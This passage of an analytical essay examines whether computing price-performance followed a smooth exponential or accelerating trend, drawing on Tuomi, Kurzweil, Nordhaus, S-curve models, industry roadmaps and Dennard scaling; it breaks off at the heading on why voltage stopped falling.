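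In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi went further and argued that Moore's law had never accurately described the development of chips, and that people had changed its meaning whenever it suited them. In 1965 it referred to a yearly doubling of the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component. By the 1980s it referred to transistors doubling every 18 months, by the early 1990s to processor power, and later in that decade to computing power at a fixed cost. With so many versions, Tuomi argued, supporters could nearly always find one that matched their data.

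Some of Tuomi's evidence comes from Moore's own papers. The latest chip in Moore's 1975 talk was a memory device with 16,384 bits. According to Tuomi, Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components, then reasoned as if it had 64,000, close to the 65,000 he had predicted ten years earlier. Intel sold the device for only a few months. Moore had also switched from the cheapest chip to the most complex one without saying so. In a 1979 paper he drew the law as an upper limit, and most of the Intel chips he plotted fell between one and three orders of magnitude below it.

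Kurzweil replied that if Tuomi were right, two computers Kurzweil had used could never have existed: a quarter-MIPS machine at MIT in 1967 that cost several million dollars, and a more recent 1,000-MIPS machine that cost $2,000. He also accused Tuomi of trying to prove that growth in information technology was linear, but Muehlhauser and Rieber point out that Tuomi never said this. Tuomi used "exponential" strictly, to mean growth at a constant rate, while Kurzweil used it loosely for any very fast growth.

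Kurzweil's two machines imply a several-million-fold improvement over roughly 35 years, or a doubling about every year and a half on average. But two points fit a steady exponential, an accelerating curve and a series of bursts and stalls equally well, so they can't settle the question Tuomi raised. Mollick (2006) shared part of Tuomi's doubt, finding that the actual performance of Moore's law did not justify the praise for it as a reliable yardstick. He also noted that companies turned its predictions into production goals. Tuomi rejected the idea that the law drove the industry in this way. He attributed the fast pace to unusual economic conditions, in which supply rather than users' needs set the direction, and expected those conditions to change.

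His critique weakens Moore's law as a precise rule more than it weakens the claim that computing became cheaper very quickly. But the long chart also has the problem he describes, that the measure changes as the trend goes on. Its early machines added whole decimal numbers, while the places of its latest ones depend partly on arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

### The curve since 2010

Koh and Magee published their data in 2006, so the rejection of the plain exponential doesn't cover later years. Kurzweil's 2012 book *How to Create a Mind* extended his chart to 2010. Muehlhauser and Rieber couldn't find his sources or establish whether he had adjusted for inflation, so they extended Koh and Magee's series themselves with figures from hardware review sites. They found continuing exponential growth in inflation-adjusted MIPS per dollar up to about 2014, but didn't report acceleration. They also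 found that one of Kurzweil's extrapolations had already failed. In *The Singularity Is Near* he had used a 2002 industry roadmap to project clock speeds to 2016, but exponential growth in clock speeds ended in 2004.

Jurvetson's more recent version extends into the 2020s. The frontier moves from ordinary processors to graphics chips and then to chips specialised for neural networks, including Nvidia's A100 and H100 and Tesla's Dojo. No Intel product has been on the frontier for over a decade. The total gain is a factor of about $10^{19}$ in some 125 years, an average doubling time of two years. Jurvetson puts the doubling time for the last 35 years at one year. A constant doubling time means ordinary exponential growth, whereas under Kurzweil's formula the doubling time should have fallen from about 1.4 years to 0.9 over that period.

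*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, added a consumer graphics card to the chart, the AMD RX 7600, which cost $270 and could do 21.4 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. The post presented this as evidence that the accelerating trend had held for 123 years, with a current doubling time of 0.93 years. According to the post, other studies found doubling times of two to three years because they covered only graphics chips, which were on the flattening part of their own S-curve.

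Kurzweil's formula allows a stricter check than the look of the chart. The prices and speeds below come from the post and its comments.

| Chip | Type of number | Operations per second per $1,000 | Year Kurzweil's curve reaches this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 7600 | 32-bit | $8.0 \times 10^{13}$ | 2016 |
| Google TPU v5e (estimated price) | 8-bit | $8.3 \times 10^{13}$ | 2016 |
| Nvidia H100 | 8-bit | $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ | 2017 |
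| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 8-bit | $8.3 \times 10^{14}$ | 2019 |

The RX 7600 was about seven years late and fell short of the curve by a factor of 135. The RTX 4090 figure is the most generous available, because it counts low-precision operations and a mode that skips zeros, but it is still too low by a factor of 13. Adjusting for inflation since Kurzweil's book would narrow these gaps by less than a factor of two. The RX 7600 could still look on-trend because the marks on the vertical axis of Jurvetson's version of the chart are a factor of 100 apart, so the card's shortfall spans little more than one interval. The post's author had also fitted the curve by eye.

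A commenter who had worked as a chip designer thought growth was slowing. In a public list of the cheapest computing at each date, the commenter found that a hundredfold gain took six years from 1997, nine years from 2003 and eleven years from 2012, or doubling times of 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years. Three intervals from one list are weak evidence, but they conflict with the accelerating growth in Kurzweil's curve.

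Another commenter blamed Nvidia's profits for the gap, arguing that price-performance might be ten times better, and close to the curve, if buyers paid only what the chips cost to make. The former chip designer replied that such estimates leave out research and development, which the improvement depends on. AMD, which made the card in question, had an operating income of $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion, so it had little room to cut prices.

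The post also forecast that by 2030 an exponential trend would make computing about 10 times cheaper, and the accelerating trend about 1,000 times cheaper. Kurzweil's own formula gives an improvement of about 260 times from 2023 to 2030, including a factor of 10 in the first three years. Epoch AI's average improvement of 49% a year for newly bought AI chips compounds to a factor of 3.3 over three years.

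The AI spending boom also directly tests the model, in which the growth rate of price-performance is proportional to the resources devoted to computing. Nvidia's annual revenue rose from $27 billion to $61 billion in one year, according to figures in the same discussion. If the industry's spending rose nearly as fast, price-performance should now be doubling at least twice as often as before. At 49% a year, it doubles every 1.7 years, about the same as the commenter's figure for the decade before the boom. New research spending takes years to improve finished chips, so growth may still accelerate, but the model as Kurzweil wrote it has no such delay.

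## Whether the move to electronic machines in the 1940s broke the trend

The move from mechanical parts to electronics in the 1940s is the change of technology most likely to have lifted computing far above its earlier trend. Nordhaus found that the cost of computation barely fell before the Second World War and then fell at a logarithmic rate of about 0.45 a year, which halves it every year and a half. He describes this as a sharp break. It is unclear whether there was also a one-time drop in cost, because that depends on how fast costs were falling before the war, and the evidence on that is poor.

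Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers made about 6,700 calculating machines in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s. The cost of a calculation hardly changed while production grew this much, so weak demand doesn't explain the slow start.

### The breaks in 1944 and 1985

Nordhaus dated the break with a Chow test, which checks whether one fitted line describes the data as well as separate lines for the years before and after a given date. The best-fitting date was 1944, though neighbouring years fit almost as well. He also estimated a rate of improvement for each decade from 235 observations.

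| Period | Logarithmic fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.006 | more than a century |
| 1945–55 | 0.451 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 0.425 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 0.363 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 0.216 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 0.743 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 0.608 | 1.1 years |

Only the accelerations in 1945 and 1985 are clearly statistically significant. The slowdown in 1975 is borderline, and the difference between the last two rates could easily be noise. The huge acceleration in 1945 coincided with the move to electronic machines, but there is no sign of a change around 1955, when computer makers began replacing vacuum tubes with transistors.

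The rate of improvement rose by 0.53 in 1985 without a new paradigm, compared with 0.44 in 1945. Nordhaus points out that the gains of the three decades to 2006 came from improving a single technology, stored-program computers with microprocessors descended from Intel's first one in 1971. Coyle and Hampton found that improvement slowed from the mid-2010s.

Part of the 1985 acceleration probably reflects the changing mix of machines in the sample. In the appendix to Nordhaus's 2002 version, a calculation on a 1985 VAX 785 minicomputer cost 33 times as much as one on an IBM PC/AT from the same year. A regression that averages over both kinds of machine will show slow progress while expensive minicomputers remain in the sample and fast progress as they drop out. If we count only the cheapest computing available to date in that appendix, cost fell at 0.31 a year from 1975 to 1985 and 0.58 from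 1985 to 1995. The acceleration remains, but it is about half as large.

The timing of the earlier slowdown is also uncertain. The 2002 version, which divides the record at the start of each decade, puts the slow period between 1960 and 1980. The 2007 version divides it in the middle of each decade and puts the slowest period between 1975 and 1985. AI Impacts reports that Sandberg and Bostrom, using McCallum's data, found slow growth in the 1970s and 1980s. Nordhaus couldn't establish the timing or the cause.

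### Why speed rose further than price-performance

The median machines of each period show that speed and cost didn't improve together.

| Period | Speed (hand calculation = 1) | Cost of a fixed amount of computing (2006 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–39 | 17.8 | 91.6 |
| 1940s | 1,670 | 25.7 |
| 1950s | 118,000 | 0.76 |

The median machine of the 1940s was 94 times as fast as its predecessor, but computing on it was only 3.6 times cheaper. In the next decade speed rose 71-fold and cost fell 34-fold. (The 0.76 corrects the apparent misprint of 76.4. The 2002 appendix supports the correction, since the median cost for its 20 machines of the 1950s is about 80 times lower than for its 14 machines of the 1940s.)

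Cost lagged behind speed because the new machines were extremely expensive. The first large automatic computers used relays, switches in which an electromagnet moves a metal contact. The contact takes time to move, which limits the speed of the whole machine. A vacuum tube switches a current with no moving parts. The Harvard Mark I of 1944, which Nordhaus classes as a relay machine, did 3.3 additions a second, and the vacuum-tube ENIAC did 5,000 two years later. The 2002 appendix allows a comparison of individual machines:

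| Machine | Technology | Speed (hand = 1) | Price (1996 dollars) | Times cheaper per calculation than by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burroughs Model 9, 1905 | Mechanical | 6.7 | 5,600 | 4.5 |
| Harvard Mark I, 1944 | Relay | 89 | 1.6 million | 1.1 |
| ENIAC, 1946 | Vacuum tube | 40,000 | 3.3 million | 250 |
| Bell Labs Model V, 1947 | Relay | 120 | 3.1 million | 0.9 |
| IBM 604, 1948 | Vacuum tube | 25,000 | 170,000 | 1,100 |
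| EDSAC, 1949 | Vacuum tube | 42,000 | 580,000 | 1,400 |

On these figures, relay computers were poor value. The Harvard Mark I was 13 times as fast as the 1905 adding machine but cost about 280 times as much, and each calculation was about four times as expensive. The Bell Labs machine was no cheaper than a clerk with a pencil. The advantage of these computers was that they could work through a long sequence of instructions without an operator entering each step. Of the 1940s relay machines in the appendix, only those of the German engineer Konrad Zuse beat the Burroughs on cost, and the price of his Z3 excludes his own labour. Relay machines mostly fell below the trend in Nordhaus's data, which fits poorly with Kurzweil's account that relays carried it from mechanical calculators to vacuum tubes.

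ENIAC cut the total cost of a calculation by a factor of about 55 compared with the adding machine. It was some 6,000 times as fast and cost nearly 600 times as much, so the capital cost per calculation fell only about tenfold. Operating costs per calculation, which for the adding machine were mostly the clerk's wages, fell about a thousandfold. The early gain in price-performance therefore came mainly from saving labour.

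EDSAC, built at the University of Cambridge, was about as fast as ENIAC and apparently much cheaper, but nobody knows what it cost. Nordhaus's notes give a range of £2,500 to $1 million, and he used Moravec's estimate of $100,000. If EDSAC cost $1 million, a calculation on it cost about 60% more than one on ENIAC. The IBM 604, a commercial product, is better evidence that vacuum tubes had made arithmetic far cheaper by the end of the decade.

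The cost of a one-off machine also included all of its development, while Burroughs could spread its development costs over thousands of sales. This makes the electronic technology of the 1940s look like worse value than it was. It also makes some of the gain appear in the 1950s instead, when companies began to build computers in series.

Larger machines may account for some of the later gain. Grosch's law, which people in the industry talked of in the 1960s, holds that performance rises with the square of cost, so a computer at twice the price would do four times the work and each calculation would cost half as much. According to Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016), Knight tested this on machines from 1950 to 1961 and found an exponent of 2.18, while a new fit for commercial work gave 2.38. If these figures are right, some of the fall in the cost of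 calculation in the 1950s came from building bigger machines rather than better ones. But Knight didn't explain where his cost figures came from, and suppliers' rental prices may have been negotiable.

### How many years early the new machines came

Median cost fell by a factor of 3.6 between 1900–39 and the 1940s. From the late nineteenth century to 1900–39 it had fallen at 0.011 a year, so the new fall was worth

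$$\frac{\ln(91.6/25.7)}{0.011} \approx 115 \text{ years}$$

of progress at the old rate. Nordhaus's growth rates imply that the two groups of machines were about 24 years apart, so the later group came about 91 years early, a little short of a large jump. But this result depends almost entirely on the assumed pre-war rate.

| Assumed pre-war fall in cost per year | Basis | Years early |
|---|---|---|
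| 0.115 | Muehlhauser and Rieber's chart, as read by AI Impacts | −13 (late) |
| 0.038 | Hand calculation to late nineteenth century | 9 |
| 0.011 | Late nineteenth century to 1900–39 | 91 |
| 0.006 | Nordhaus's 2007 regression | 188 |
| Zero, or rising cost | Nordhaus's 2002 regression | No finite value |

The estimate of 0.006 has a standard error of 0.010, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the 2002 regression, cost before 1940 rises by 0.015 a year, which is also indistinguishable from zero. If cost was flat or rising, the old trend would never have reached the 1940s level, and the measure doesn't work. The first row is only illustrative, because it combines a rate from one dataset with a fall in cost from another. The 1940s machines could therefore have been anything from slightly late to centuries early.

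The jump in speed is better established. Speed grew at a rate of 0.024 a year from the late nineteenth century to 1900–39, and the machines of the 1940s arrived about 165 years earlier than they would have at that rate. They were still 49 years early at the faster rate of 0.062 a year, which Nordhaus gives for the move from hand calculation to nineteenth-century machines.

The clearest departure in cost came a decade later. Cost fell 34-fold between the 1940s and the 1950s, in about nine years. Even at the fastest pre-war rate in the table, that fall would have taken 31 years, so the machines of the 1950s were at least two decades ahead of the pre-war trend. By then, though, it may make more sense to treat the faster pace as a new trend. At the postwar rate of 0.45 a year, cost should have fallen about 58-fold in nine years, so the actual fall was slightly slower than the new trend.

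### A break or a bend

Nordhaus thinks the break was real partly because it coincided with the arrival of relays, vacuum tubes and the idea of storing programs in memory, all within a few years. The first electronic machines also fit his date of 1944. According to *Historical Perspective*, a team at Bletchley Park that included Alan Turing built the codebreaking machine Colossus in 1943. The work stayed secret until 1970, and the group had little influence on commercial British computers. ENIAC followed in 1946.

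Nagy and colleagues were cautious about the breakpoints they fitted, because smooth curves matched their data about as well. In 2002 Nordhaus estimated an acceleration of 0.40 a year in 1940, nearly 28 standard errors from zero. The estimate is probably less significant than that if errors close together in time are correlated, as Nagy and colleagues found in their own series. Still, it is hard to doubt that progress accelerated around the war.

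Nordhaus's postwar rates are evidence against a smooth curve. Under steady acceleration, the rate would rise each decade, but his estimates fall from 0.45 to 0.22 over four decades before jumping to 0.74. A single wartime break doesn't fit these estimates either, because a second break is needed in 1985. Nagy and colleagues saw the same weakness in piecewise curves.

The best way to decide between the two readings is to find out how fast price-performance improved before the war. In Muehlhauser and Rieber's chart, as AI Impacts reads it, price-performance improved about 250-fold in the 48 years before the 1940s. The postwar rate would then be only about four times the pre-war one, and a smoothly accelerating curve could account for much of that change. If Nordhaus is right that cost barely changed before the war, a smooth curve would explain the data much less well.

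Nordhaus's pre-war data may understate technical progress, partly because wages rose. The appendix implies that the inflation-adjusted hourly cost of running a calculator roughly doubled between the 1905 Burroughs and a 1935 Marchant, so even an unchanged machine would have become more expensive to use. Buyers did bear this cost, but it came from higher pay rather than worse technology. The speed ratings are also crude. For a 1919 Victor adding machine, the notes cite a reference service that gave only two speeds for adding machines. The appendix gives the Victor and the Marchant the same rating because they added at the same speed, although the Marchant multiplied five times as fast.

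Correcting for multiplication doesn't always reveal progress, however. The IBM 601, a punched-card machine of 1933, multiplied more than three times as fast as an adding tabulator of 1907, but its rating counts only addition. When Moravec's formula is applied to their listed speeds, the two machines have roughly equal costs per calculation. At the rate of improvement AI Impacts infers from the other dataset, the later machine should have been about 20 times cheaper per calculation. This comparison covers only two machines, but it favours Nordhaus's flat pre-war trend.

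Historians could probably settle the question with prices, operator hours and timed tests on the same mix of additions and multiplications for the best punched-card machines and desk calculators from about 1905 to 1940. If the best machines of the late 1930s were 20 or more times cheaper per calculation than those of 1907, electronics sped up a trend that was already fast, but if they were about equal, there was a real break. The data would probably not need to be much more precise than existing speed estimates, which disagree by a factor of three, because the two outcomes differ by a factor of 20 or more.

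## How overlapping S-curves produce a smooth overall trend

By Nordhaus's figures, computing improved at nearly the same rate before and after transistors began to replace vacuum tubes in the mid-1950s. The usual explanation, which Kurzweil also gives, is that each technology follows an S-curve. It improves slowly while engineers learn to make it work, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits, by which time another technology is ready to take over. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on whether computing can keep up with the growing volume of DNA data, likewise describes Moore's law as many S-curves superimposed. But successive S-curves can produce a staircase as easily as a straight line, so this explanation is incomplete.

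The most common formula for an S-curve is the logistic:

$$P(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

On a logistic curve, performance $P$ approaches a ceiling $K$ and reaches half of it at time $t_0$. With steepness $k$, going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about $4.4/k$ years. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field's methods, lists one other curve that forecasters use as often, the Gompertz curve, which is asymmetric and grows fastest at about 37% of the ceiling instead of 50%.

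### When technologies compete

If two technologies do the same job, the frontier at each date is the higher of their curves. Suppose the incumbent doubles its price-performance every four years, and a newcomer is a sixteenth as good but doubles every year. The newcomer catches up after 5.3 years. From then on the frontier doubles every year instead of every four, but it doesn't jump, because the two curves are equal where they cross.

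Now suppose the newcomer's makers don't sell it until year eight. By then it is four times as good as the incumbent, so its launch moves the frontier forward at once by as much as eight years of progress at the old rate. Competition therefore prevents jumps only if new technologies go on sale while they are still worse than the ones they will replace.

Competition also does not keep the growth rate steady. If the incumbent technology has stopped improving, the best available price-performance stays flat until a rival technology matches it, then rises sharply.

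### When improvements multiply

Many improvements aren't rivals. Finer lines, larger chips and better circuit layouts can all go into the same chip, and their effects multiply. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If each improvement's contribution to log performance follows a logistic curve, then

$$\ln P(t) = \sum_n \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(t - nT)}}$$

where each improvement eventually multiplies performance by $e^a$ and a new one reaches its midpoint every $T$ years. The average logarithmic growth rate is $a/T$. Dividing the growth rate at any moment by this average gives

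$$\frac{kT}{4} \sum_n \operatorname{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{k(t - nT)}{2}\right)$$

The function $\operatorname{sech}^2$ is a smooth bump that equals one at its centre and falls towards zero on both sides. The smoothness of the overall trend depends on $kT$, the steepness of the curves multiplied by their spacing.

When $kT = 4$, where $k$ is the steepness of each S-curve and $T$ is the time between successive improvements, each improvement takes $1.1T$ to go from 10% to 90% complete, so neighbouring curves overlap a lot. At the midpoint of one improvement, it alone supplies growth equal to the long-run average, and its two neighbours add 7% each, bringing the total to 114% of the average. Halfway between two midpoints, the nearest two improvements supply 42% each and the next two 1% each, for a total of 86%. Growth therefore stays within about 14% of its average.

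| $kT$ | Time from 10% to 90%, relative to spacing | Slowest growth, relative to average | Fastest growth, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.10 | 0.86 | 1.14 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 1.53 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 2.00 |

No real industry produces identical improvements at equal intervals, but this illustration shows how much the steadiness of the growth rate depends on overlap. If each improvement takes half as long and the spacing stays the same, an almost constant rate becomes one that varies sevenfold.

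The level of performance is much steadier than its growth rate. Even with $kT = 8$, performance is never ahead of or behind the straight trend line by more than 0.14 of the spacing between S-curves. If a tenfold improvement came along every ten years, the largest deviation would be 1.4 years, or a factor of about 1.4, which is too small to see on a century-long chart.

Some evidence suggests that real chips behaved in this uneven way. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) tracked the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, first from Fairchild and later from Intel. They counted transistors per square millimetre, because transistors per chip also rise when chips get bigger. They found six waves of growth, centred on 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for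 at least three.

Their model adds logistic curves for density itself, not for its logarithm, so the $kT$ arithmetic doesn't apply to it directly. Each wave's ceiling is 8 to 22 times as high as the one before, so the newest wave soon far exceeds the rest and the sum behaves much like a race between rivals. The fitted steepness averages 0.8 a year, while the rise in the ceilings implies long-run growth of about 0.31 a year. Within a wave, then, density grew roughly two and a half times as fast as the long-run trend, and between waves it hardly grew at all.

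I would expect the true path to be somewhat smoother than that.

Burg and Ausubel got their starting values from an algorithm that searched for steep rises followed by flat stretches. A flat stretch at one company may reflect its product schedule more than the state of the art.

### Why newcomers seldom start far ahead

A new technology competes with one that manufacturers have spent decades learning to make. The first products come from small production runs with many defects, so they are expensive even if the underlying physics is better. Their makers therefore look for buyers who want something the older technology can't offer and will accept poor performance on the usual measure. Income from those buyers pays for improvements to the products on sale, which remain behind the older technology on that measure until the two curves cross.

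Clayton Christensen, a business scholar, found this pattern in the history of disk drives. New firms sold novel drive designs in emerging markets. The leading manufacturers ignored those markets because their biggest customers had no use for the new designs. The designs improved quickly, and the new firms eventually took over the established markets.

Printers and screens followed similar paths, according to *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012). Inkjet printers had the lowest resolution in their market when they appeared, but later became the dominant type. Liquid-crystal displays, which date from 1967 in the paper's data, had the advantage of being compact but didn't overtake cathode-ray tubes on resolution until 1996. The tubes then regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001. When an incumbent technology keeps improving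 like this, the new one overtakes it later, and any jump in the overall trend is smaller.

This smooth trend depends on a market for new technologies while they are still inferior. ENIAC didn't need such a market because the US Army paid for it, so it could start out far faster than the machines it replaced. This may be part of why computing speed jumped in the 1940s.

### From vacuum tubes to transistors

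The transistor fits the gradual pattern fairly well, though the evidence is thin. Bell Labs invented it in 1947, and hearing-aid makers were among the first buyers because they cared more about size and battery life than price. Moore later told a US National Academies meeting that a study made several years after the invention had forecast that the cost of making a transistor would soon fall to 60 cents. Transistors evidently still cost more than that when the study was made, and a computer needed thousands of them.

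Tube computers were also improving quickly. At Nordhaus's rate, the cost of computing fell about 90-fold from 1945 to 1955, when nearly all electronic computers used tubes. A transistor computer 50 times as cost-effective as the machines of 1945 would therefore have been less cost-effective than the tube computers of 1955.

Nordhaus's connected line segments can't show a jump in level around 1955, so comparing two similar machines is a better test. IBM's 7090 of 1959 was largely a transistorised version of its 709, a tube machine released a little over a year earlier, and IBM described it as six times as fast. If the price was the same, the gain equalled $\ln(6)/0.425 = 4.2$ years of progress at Nordhaus's rate for the period, which put the 7090 about three years ahead of trend. Even if the price had halved, it would have been less than five years ahead, well short of the ten-year threshold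 for a moderate jump.

One pair of machines from one manufacturer can't show what happened across the industry. Transistors had also had twelve years to mature by 1959, and cheaper or slower transistor machines were already on sale, but we would expect that delay if computing improved gradually.

### Roadmaps

The overlap between curves may also be deliberate. In 1992 the US Semiconductor Industry Association, worried about competition from Japan, sponsored the first of a series of technology roadmaps. According to Irei's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, each one covered 15 years, or five generations of chips at three-year intervals, and set numerical targets for each generation. At first the main target was to quadruple the number of bits on a memory chip every three years. Working groups then translated this into requirements for lithography (printing circuit patterns), materials, wiring,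 testing and so on.

The National Academies' report *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) describes the work of hundreds of scientists and engineers on one semiconductor roadmap. The first two generations on the roadmap relied on well-understood methods, which companies were expected to develop at their own expense. The next two had candidate technologies that still needed feasibility studies. Problems in the fifth often had no known solutions, and universities and government laboratories were supposed to look for some.

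Shared targets could smooth progress by limiting both jumps and stalls. A chip generation needs dozens of tools and materials at once, so a supplier who is three years early gains little until the others are ready. A supplier who is running late can see the problem coming and put more people on it.

It is less clear how much effect the roadmaps had. Moore's law had held for 25 years when the first one appeared, so they can't explain its early steadiness. Irei concludes that they served only as guides, like the advice of expert consultants, because they contained no plans for carrying out the research and took no account of markets. Memory also fell behind schedule. The 1994 roadmap called for 256 times as many bits per chip in 2010 as in 1998, but the actual increase was about 32 times, going by the slower pace that Muehlhauser and Rieber quote from a standard textbook.

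Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* presents the opposite view, that Moore's law was inherent in the technology and that engineers who didn't know about it would also have reduced costs exponentially. The article points to solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing, where costs also fell exponentially. These examples are a reason to doubt that roadmaps were essential, but those industries had their own targets and competitors, so they don't show what would happen without any coordination.

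### Rising research effort

Another possibility is that the industry kept spending more as improvement got harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. They estimate that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. By that estimate, if the number of researchers had never risen, a doubling that took two years then would now take about 36 years.

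Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of the study, objects to treating exponential growth as the natural baseline. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added far more transistors than the first and unsurprisingly took more people. This is a fair complaint about the phrase "harder to find", but a constant growth rate still required a large and continuing increase in effort.

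The money for research came from a growing market. According to the National Academies, semiconductor manufacturing rose from 0.09% of US GDP in 1965 to almost 1% in 2000. Sales growth of that kind can pay for more research each year. It also tends to change gradually, which would help keep the trend smooth. But it can't continue indefinitely, because another tenfold rise in the industry's share would take it to almost a tenth of the economy.

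Rising research effort explains why the trend continued for so long, but it doesn't explain as well why the rate was so even. For the rate to stay constant, the number of researchers had to grow about as fast as their productivity fell, which was not guaranteed. A shared target could have kept the rate steady if companies hired more researchers whenever they fell behind it. It may therefore be better to combine roadmaps and research spending into one explanation.

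### Averaging over many inventions

Progress would also look smooth if it came from many small inventions. Suppose they are equally valuable and arrive independently at random. If an average of $n$ arrive in each period, the total gain in a period typically differs from its average by a fraction $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 50% for four inventions and 10% for a hundred.

Overlapping S-curves may explain why whole fields improve more smoothly than their parts. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) argues that S-curves describe components and product generations, while the best performance in a whole field improves exponentially over the long run. However, it bases this conclusion on record-breaking values, which tend to hide stalls.

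The weak point of the argument is its assumption that improvements arrive independently. If a hundred improvements in chip design all depend on the same advance in lithography, they arrive together and don't average out into a smooth trend. This could produce waves like the ones Burg and Ausubel found, even if thousands of inventions contributed to them.

### Evidence for irregular steps

Sood and colleagues tested whether technologies follow smooth curves. They collected a total of 804 years of observations on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory, screens and data transfer. For each technology, they recorded the best commercial product on one measure, such as bytes per square inch. They then forecast the last five years of data from the earlier years.

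Their own model, Step and Wait, assumes that performance stays flat for a while and then rises abruptly. It estimates the size of each step and the length of each wait from the technology's own history and from the other technologies. The median errors below are for the versions that used no further information, and are converted from logarithms into factors.

| Forecasting method | Typical error |
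|---|---|
| Step and Wait | 1.22 times |
| No change at all | 1.27 times |
| Logistic | 1.31 times |
| Gompertz | 1.36 times |
| Exponential | 1.57 times |

A forecast of no change over five years was more accurate than both S-curves. This counts against S-curves as a forecasting tool, but it is weaker evidence about computing because many of the 25 technologies improved slowly. Incandescent lamps, for example, improved by about 12% every 20 years. For computing at Nordhaus's recent rates, a forecast of no change would be wrong by a factor of 20 after five years.

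The finding that progress comes in steps also depends partly on what counts as a step. Any series that tracks the best product available is flat until somebody releases a better one, and Sood and colleagues counted every improvement as a step, however small. Whether the overall trend looks smooth depends on the size of the steps. Magnetic storage improved by about 42% every 15 months, which looks smooth over a long period, but the steps are still visible in optical storage, which improved 3.6-fold about every 11 years.

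Some technologies stalled for much longer and then recovered. Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lamps stagnated for almost 20 years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, then improved substantially and regained the lead. This pattern does not fit an S-curve, which flattens only once.

Christensen objected that the standard picture of intersecting S-curves misdescribes how one technology replaces another. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), he found that new disk-drive firms had an advantage when components were put together in a new way, which he called architectural change, but not when a component itself improved. Established firms were good at adopting new components. A chart of intersecting S-curves puts every technology on the same measure of performance, so it doesn't show the years when a new design is winning customers for other reasons. The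 overall trend can still be smooth, but someone tracking only the usual measure won't anticipate the successor.

### Why fitted S-curves predict so little

Early on, a logistic curve is almost identical to an exponential. The two differ by only 5% when the logistic is at 5% of its ceiling, and by 11% when it is at 10%. Data with errors of that size therefore contain almost no information about where the ceiling is, and by the time the curve has clearly bent, a forecast of the ceiling is much less useful. Even if a forecaster correctly identifies the point of fastest growth, the estimate depends on the formula, because the ceiling is 2 times the level at that point for a logistic curve and 2.7 times for a Gompertz curve.

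The number of curves to fit is also unclear. Burg and Ausubel described the same chip data with two waves, centred on 1979 and 2008, as well as with six. Six fitted somewhat better, even after a penalty for the extra parameters, but the two versions differ considerably on when progress slowed. Both level off at roughly 10 million transistors per square millimetre. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, about ten times that density. The H100 is a different kind of chip from a different manufacturer, and a seventh wave could accommodate it. But if waves can always be added, the model is compatible with any outcome.

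A flattening curve may not indicate a physical limit. The Rebecca Henderson study cited in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* found that the apparent flattening of optical lithography didn't last. Performance can also level off because companies have moved their research money elsewhere. In *Choosing Technology*, Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020) question why S-curves appear so regularly if entrepreneurs' choices shape how a technology develops.

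Predicting that a successor will arrive is harder still. Bits&Chips quotes a forecast that the cost per bit and per switch will keep falling indefinitely after Moore's law ends. The argument for this is mostly that new technologies have taken over before, but Kurzweil's five technologies give only four handovers, and the one to relays mostly raised costs. The sample is also biased, because people draw century-long charts of the functions for which a successor arrived. When processor clock speed fell off its exponential trend in 2004, chip makers put more cores on each chip, which kept transistor counts rising, but no new technology returned clock speed to its old trend.

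## Transistor shrinking and the stall in single-thread speed

Clock speed stalled in the mid-2000s because of heat. For about three decades, making a transistor smaller had also made it faster and cut the power it used, so each new chip could run faster without getting hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. When it ended, chip makers could still fit more transistors on a chip, but they could no longer run all of them faster without overheating the chip.

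### One generation of Dennard scaling

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when every dimension of a transistor, and every voltage applied to it, shrinks by the same factor κ. The electric field inside the transistor stays the same, because voltage and distance fall together. Electrons move at the same speed over a shorter distance, so the delay falls by a factor of κ. Current also falls by a factor of κ, so power per transistor (voltage times current) falls by a factor of κ². Since κ² times as many transistors fit into the same area, power per unit area stays constant.

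They checked this by building transistors with κ = 5. The small transistors behaved electrically like the large ones once voltage and current were on a scale five times smaller, except that their electrons moved about 10% less freely.

The power a chip uses for switching is roughly

$$P = N \times C \times V^2 \times f$$

where $N$ is the number of transistors, $C$ the capacitance of each (the charge it takes to raise its voltage by one volt), $V$ the supply voltage and $f$ the clock frequency. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), κ has typically been 1.4 per chip generation. The number of transistors then rises by 1.96, capacitance falls to 0.71 of its old value, voltage squared falls to 0.51 and frequency rises by 1.4. Multiplying these gives 1.96 × 0.71 × 0.51 × 1.4 ≈ 1. The new chip has almost twice as many transistors, each switching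 1.4 times as often, so it can do about 2.7 times as much switching for the same power.

### Why voltage stopped falling

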